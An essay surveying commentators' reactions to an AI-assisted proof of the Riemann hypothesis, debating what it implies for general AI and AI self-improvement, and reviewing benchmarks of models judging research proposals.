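Once the proof was out, commentators disagreed about what it meant for general AI. Romero (2026) wrote in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that nothing gets more historic than this. Yates thought it might be the "Move 37" moment of mathematics, and that people would remember it as when AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest thing their minds do. That judgement about what is hard for humans may be true, but it doesn't imply that AI can now do everything people find easier.

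In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result amazing but said it reminded him of Deep Blue's win at chess, a special-purpose use of brute force that "didn't generalize to all that much else". He gave two main reasons. First, the work depended on Lean, the language in which a computer checks each step, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written for it over years. Medicine and business have no equivalent. Second, Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had guided the AI for months, which Marcus thought general AI would have made unnecessary.

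The reason about Lean is strong, and it fits METR's finding that models do best where a computer can score the result. The reason about guidance is weaker, because no mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis alone either, so needing help with it cannot show that a machine lacks general intelligence. Alpöge also wrote that he had guided the work to the right setting, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

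"Brute force" is a worse description of this proof than it was of Deep Blue. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) explains that the AI systems draw on published mathematics, propose a strategy, divide the problem into smaller claims, try to prove each one and abandon the attempts that fail. She calls this much more like the work of a research team than fancy arithmetic. By her count, people solved about three famous open problems a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. Those 13 came from fields ranging from geometry to theoretical physics. Deep Blue could play only chess, whereas Claude also writes software and answers letters. The missing premise in the argument from skill to general intelligence is therefore much closer to true of Claude than of Deep Blue.

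Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, questioned the idea that October's results meant superintelligence was imminent. He accepted that the results were a great achievement, but pointed out that people had given the machines both the problems and the history of earlier work on them, and choosing a good problem is also part of research.

### A warning sign named in advance

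Häggström draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Marcus. He argues that mathematical ability has a lot in common with the ability to do AI research, so the proof suggests that within months AI may be good enough to start improving itself. His argument rests on the similarity between these two kinds of work, not on how hard or admired mathematics is. That is the right sort of premise, but the similarity needs its own evidence.

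The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, stressed that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. This counters the suspicion that companies were advertising whichever famous problems happened to be easy for AI, but a test named in advance can still be a poor measure of progress. Kasparov and Hofstadter also said in advance what a chess win would mean, and they were wrong. People may have made the same mistake again if they picked the Riemann hypothesis because it was the hardest and most famous problem they could think of.

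Yudkowsky's claim about the future was narrower than his metaphor of a canary in a coal mine. He said the methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", and that this includes improving AI. Others replied that a problem solved sooner than expected may just have been easier than expected. Häggström reports that Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, granted this but said that finding far more efficient AI methods might then be easier than expected too. Soares is right that the surprise should make people less sure which tasks will resist machines, but they can't infer from it which of those tasks machines will master next.

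Betting markets give a rough measure of how far some people changed their minds. Mowshowitz quotes a report that the implied probability of someone settling P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to more than 50 per cent in a week, which multiplies the odds by more than 19. He thought this was an overreaction, although he also thought 5 per cent had been too low. Such a large increase is easier to justify here than for general AI, because P versus NP, like the Riemann hypothesis, is a mathematical problem with a checkable answer. The Riemann proof and OpenAI's announcement of a major result on multiplying matrices the same week both contributed to the rise. Investors were barely impressed. Marcus noted that Anthropic's share price hardly moved in after-hours trading.

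### What counts as a proof

Some responses look like current examples of the AI effect. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. The page introducing their article calls this a "radical new definition". By that definition Claude and Alpöge have not produced a proof, because the argument is 17 million lines of code that no human has read through. Alpöge's attempt to write it in ordinary language took more than 250,000 pages.

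The value behind the definition is old, though the definition arrived at a convenient moment. The mathematician William Thurston, who died in 2012, said that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opened with that line in April, seven months before the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that Tao argued at a congress that summer for less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on digesting and explaining results. Mathematicians who always cared most about understanding have not changed their standard, but it is harder to say that of those who gave their highest honours to whoever proved a theorem first and now say that proving theorems was never the point.

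This dispute has little bearing on progress in AI. Lean's checks establish that the hypothesis is true, whatever people call the document that proves it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", but his complaint is about what people have learned so far and does not diminish the machine's achievement.

### Choosing between research proposals

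While AI was solving famous problems, it was doing badly at a task with almost no public prestige, judging proposals for research on AI safety. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built *TASTE* to measure how well models do this. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly confident, and estimated that a human expert would agree with the final verdicts 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

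With only 92 pairs, random guessing would reach 60 per cent about one time in 25, so the test is weak evidence that Fable 5 had any skill. It also treats human opinion as the right answer, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the judges had too few resources to reach a considered opinion. Experts agree only 77 per cent of the time, so the test isn't an example of machines failing at something people find easy.

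*IdeaTaste* (2026) partly avoids the problem of relying on agreement. It had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature published up to 2025, then compared them with the papers that scientists published in 2026. The models took up many of the same topics and methods, but rarely arrived at the concrete approaches that the scientists pursued. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals lower, most of all on their chance of success. The proposals that matched no human paper did worst, so the models probably weren't finding good ideas that people had missed.

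These results count against the strongest form of Häggström's argument, because AI researchers have to choose what to try before there is anything to test, and the models are weak at making that choice. The results count less against Yudkowsky's claim about things one can definitely test, since a developer who can run thousands of experiments may not need to choose them very well.
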